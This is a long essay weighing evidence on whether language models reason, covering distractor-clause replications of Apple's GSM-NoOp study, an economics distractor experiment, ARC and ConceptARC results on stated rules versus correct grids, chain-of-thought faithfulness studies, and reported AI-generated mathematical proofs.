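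An independent replication in March 2026 tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 of the altered problems, and 945 were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's paper. The replicators then used GPT-5.5 to check each clause and kept only those it classified as truly irrelevant. On the remaining problems, the three models lost between zero and two points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

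One clause that passed mentioned a store's discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem where the customer was buying fewer. One that failed said that some of a basketball player's three-point shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could change the score.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the replicators used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out. The difference must therefore come from the clauses rather than from improvements to the model.

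But the replication has serious limits. It kept only 117 of the 945 problems, so it could miss a real drop of a few points, though not one of 30 points. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Opus 4.6, which also judged them, would have kept 36%. The two models often disagreed about particular clauses, but the drop was close to zero whichever one did the filtering.

Another problem is that both judges are LLMs. If LLMs are bad at recognizing irrelevant information, the judges would call ambiguous exactly the clauses likely to mislead another LLM, and the filter would remove the problems that best reveal this weakness. Human judges would avoid this. It would be even better to give the problems to people and see which clauses mislead them, as Mitchell in effect suggested when she complained about the missing human comparison.

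Ambiguity doesn't excuse all the models' mistakes in Apple's paper either. Liam's problem asks for the current price and states that the lower prices were last year's. Only a very generous reading of Oliver's problem gives 185 kiwis.

### Irrelevant passages in an economics exam

School math has become too easy to reveal much about the best models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Each problem has one correct answer, which the passage is not supposed to change. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and gave each model every version five times, producing over 45,000 graded answers.

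The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

If deliberation helps a solver to set distractions aside, reasoning models should have suffered less. They lost almost as many points as the others:

| Type of model | Number | Without the passage | With it | Loss in points |
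|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu calls this a null result because the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, though the experiment can't show that they are zero. It included only five models without a reasoning mode. You can also read the table more favorably to reasoning models, since they lost about 17% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while the models without a reasoning mode lost about 31%.

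The written solutions got worse along with the answers. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer followed from the steps shown about as often as before. This resembles the kiwi problem, where the models did the arithmetic correctly but should not have included the five small kiwis in it.

Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. That is sensible, but most readers can't check whether the passages are truly irrelevant, which is the point in dispute about GSM-NoOp. This test had no human comparison either.

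### Which claims hold, and for which models

The claim that new names and numbers lower accuracy is clearly true of Phi-2 and less certain for a few other small models from 2024 or earlier. Larger numbers in the altered problems explain much of the drop. The claim never really applied to GPT-4o, and o1-preview's drop of about three points could be due to chance.

Irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of all 25 models by far too much to be chance. For GPT-4o, most of the drop may have come from ambiguous wording, and the two Claude models from the replication also did well when the clauses were clear. Nobody has run the same check on the smaller models, whose scores fell much more. Irrelevant text can still mislead newer models on difficult problems, if Akimitsu's passages are as harmless as intended.

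Apple's broadest claim, that LLMs can't reason logically, doesn't follow from these results. A model with a general method for word problems could still misjudge which facts it is meant to use. That would be a failure of robustness in Mitchell's sense, and a serious one for anyone relying on the answer, but it wouldn't show that the model has no method. Her use of the kiwi problem in 2026 fairly illustrates uneven performance in the models Apple tested, but the economics experiment is more relevant evidence about current models.

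## Reasoning models: right answers and the reasons for them

When a model answers 185 kiwis instead of 190, you can see roughly where it went wrong. You learn less from a right answer, since a model can reach it by a method that only happens to work. Mitchell has emphasized this point more since reasoning models began to do well on a test she respects.

### The ARC puzzles and o3

That test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1), which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A single unstated rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. LLMs usually get the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each color.

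In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell lists the assumptions that attracted her to ARC. A solver should need basic ideas about objects and space, little or no training on ARC itself, and only a few examples for each puzzle. Ideally, it would also use little computation.

Before 2024, no program had scored above about 35% on the private test set, and that year's best competition entries reached about 55%. On a similar test of 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 then scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A sample is one complete attempt, and Mitchell's understanding is that o3 submitted whichever answer came up most often. Voting helps because mistakes vary. If the wrong grids all differ, the right grid can win even if it turns up in only 30% of the attempts.

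The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle at later prices. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the competition, had paid people about $5.

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, older LLMs retrieve a stored procedure and apply it, while o3 can assemble a new procedure for an unfamiliar task. He was guessing about the mechanism, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. He also pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

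Mitchell found the scores amazing too, but she noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of ARC's 400 public training puzzles and that the higher score took a huge amount of computation. The training seems the smaller concern, since ARC's organizers publish those puzzles to show developers what kinds of concepts to expect.

She was more interested in whether o3 had used the abstractions that ARC was meant to test. As a warning, she cited a neural network that played the video game *Breakout* very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. To find out whether o3 had a similar weakness, she wanted to see the tests on variants described earlier and studies of how well such systems explain their own reasoning.

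### The ARC benchmarks in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles, and Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on it. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four teams scored above 85% in the next year's results, which came out on 4 December 2026. The best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the evaluation as offline, with hidden puzzles, so the winning programs, unlike o3, didn't need a company's servers. But Faisal credits the year's progress partly to systems that adapt at test time. Mitchell had considered one form of this, retraining an LLM on each puzzle, a departure from ARC's assumptions.

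ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games whose rules and goal the player isn't told. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard software for connecting it to the games, which keeps only the notes the model writes. With software that also kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

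OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. The low scores therefore reflected poor memory settings as well as the model's ability. In Mitchell's terms, the model's performance understated its competence.

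ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it used to track events and plan its moves. In March 2026, Mitchell had told Riley that dealing with novelty takes something like a "world model", with analogy as part of it, and that she didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is strong evidence against her view for small games with fixed rules, but it doesn't establish how far the capacity extends to messier situations.

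### ConceptARC: asking for the rule as well

An ARC score counts correct grids and ignores how the solver got them. Mitchell's group tried to fill that gap with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule and then give the grid. (This is the study behind Mitchell's October 2025 post. The team has since retitled it and last revised it in October 2026.)

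The team sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an "unintended" rule fitted all the examples without capturing that concept, and an incorrect rule didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colors and should output the middle one. Claude got the puzzle right, but its rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. If the colors are numbered 2, 5, 9, each value appears once, so the rule returns 5, which is also the middle. If you renumber the colors so that the row reads 5, 2, 9, the middle is 2 but the rule still returns 5.

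The table shows the results when the models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code. The comparison group were online participants in an earlier study, who saw the puzzles as pictures. The last four columns give percentages of the correct grids only.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
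| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73% | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 matched people on accuracy, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that didn't capture the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. The models also referred to cells, rows and numbers more often in their rules, while people referred to shapes and objects.

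When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models did far worse, but accuracy understated how well they could identify the rules. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles and the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could describe a transformation correctly and still produce the wrong grid.

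The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. Nearly a fifth of people's correct answers came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers relied on the intended concept, the share of people's correct answers that missed it would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

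People also never saw the digits that stood for the colors, so they couldn't have sorted the colors by number. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if given text. Beger and colleagues reply that others had cited high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the study's results do undercut that inference.

Contamination is another worry, because ConceptARC dates from 2023 and the models may have trained on it. If they had seen the answers, their accuracy would be inflated, which would strengthen the case against relying on accuracy. Seeing descriptions of the intended rules would inflate the share of their rules that were intended as well. Neither explains why a model would come up with an odd rule about sorted color codes.

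The team also tried the kind of variant Mitchell had asked for in 2024. They replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@", which shouldn't matter because the digits are arbitrary labels. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual format. They call the experiment preliminary, and punctuation may be harder for an LLM to read. Even with the symbols, GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

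### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

The ConceptARC results depend on the stated rules being faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model got its answers. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the grids followed from the rules given with them. This agreement doesn't show that the rules produced the grids, since the model had already done its hidden reasoning before writing either.

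The unintended rules are probably more trustworthy. A model that invents an explanation afterwards can imitate plenty of human writing about shapes and objects, but is unlikely to invent an explanation based on color codes. But individual rules are unstable. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category in all three runs only about 55% of the time. The percentages therefore describe the models' general tendencies better than their approach to any one puzzle.

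In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell summed up the evidence on chains of thought. Training models to produce them improves accuracy, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. She added that much of the text isn't even useful and that "you can actually take it out."

Her last point matches a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which examined leading open reasoning models on math questions. Between 30% and 60% of the models' written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and cutting half the steps barely hurt performance. But the other 40% to 70% had a larger effect. People's rough work also contains repetition and dead ends, so unnecessary steps don't show that the rest of the reasoning is fake.

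Work from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab is stronger evidence against the idea that the words in a chain of thought matter. In 2025 his group replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. When the group trained the model only on correct chains, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. An earlier study from New York University found that rows of dots could replace a readable chain.

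Kambhampati hypothesizes that the extra text works like mumbling to jog your memory, making the model more likely to retrieve a suitable answer from what it has absorbed. The results fit this account, but they also fit one in which the model does real inference inside the network and uses the extra text mainly as room for computation. Whether a chain of thought looks sensible or silly is therefore poor evidence of whether the model reasons.

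### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known criticism of reasoning models is another Apple paper, "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025). It tested the models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and reported that their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious interest in the matter and offered no new test results, but he said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

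Kambhampati thinks the paper exposed a limit on how many steps a model can follow reliably, and that the limit is higher in newer models. He and Bubeck would both expect a current model to solve the puzzles that older models failed. They would presumably disagree about much larger puzzles, so testing models on those would be more informative.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has argued that individual failures can't prove that a model doesn't reason. He is right, and Mitchell's definition allows for mistakes. But a pattern of failures can still be informative. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4's unexpected success at shift 13 revealed a memorized shortcut, which no single wrong answer would have done.

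### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence that reasoning models do more than memorize comes from mathematics. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about two pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid with well-chosen spacing. In May 2026 the OpenAI model showed that some arrangements do much better than such a grid.

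By July, according to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where removing one line never cuts off part of the network, you can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice.

Recall can't explain new results like these, and matching a problem to a familiar solution doesn't explain them well either, since mathematicians who knew the standard methods had tried for decades. The hypothesis can still hold in a much looser form, like Kambhampati's, in which a model recombines known techniques on a large scale and keeps what works. But mathematicians also build proofs out of known techniques, so if "memorization" includes this, it is no longer distinct from reasoning.

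Mitchell has reservations about how OpenAI's model searched for the unit distance proof. She told Quanta Magazine that the proof reminded her of an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She would like to know how many wrong turns the OpenAI model took and how it recognized the right path.

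Outsiders can't easily find out. Bubeck says that OpenAI released the chain of thought, but the company published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. He also says that the model reasoned without an automatic proof checker. If so, it could judge its own ideas, which is the most important difference between it and Lenat's program.

She also doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to everything else. IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov didn't lead to comparable success in other fields. The comparison is limited, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as general-purpose.

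Mitchell concedes that an opaque method, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, can be good enough when people can check its results. She still wants right answers for the right reasons "so you can trust these things" in other areas. She describes a system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but turned out to answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Anyone who trusted its score and asked a less revealing question about a diagram would have got a guess.

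### Has Mitchell moved the goalposts?

A commenter on Mitchell's ConceptARC post accused her of setting up an argument she can't lose. The commenter wrote that she takes a model's failure on a test as support for her skepticism and dismisses a success as a shortcut. The commenter also accused her of building humanness into her definition of intelligence, so that no machine could qualify.

The first charge doesn't fit the record. In December 2024, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* said a good test should include variations on a concept and named ConceptARC as an attempt to provide them. It also said researchers should look at how well systems explain themselves in terms of the abstractions being tested. Mitchell's group did this the following year and reported its findings, including the result with pictures, which favored the models. In 2026 she readily called the unit distance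 proof creative.

The second charge has more merit. Mitchell's 2023 definition requires a method that handles every problem of the same kind, but not necessarily a human method. ConceptARC's "intended" category depends on human concepts, and some rules outside it look general. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to blank out any magenta cell next to a black area that connects to the edge of the grid. The team classified this as unintended because it relies on connections between neighboring cells instead of the idea of containment. But on a grid, being connected to the edge is a good definition of being outside, and the rule should work for enclosures of any size or shape.

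The share of unintended rules therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often the models lacked a general method. Beger and colleagues say that such rules differ from the ones people use but aren't incorrect. They could distinguish Gemini's rule from Claude's color-sorting by applying each to new versions of its puzzle, with renumbered colors and different shapes. That would be the first test on Mitchell's 2024 list, variations on a given task, and it wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a rule sounds human.
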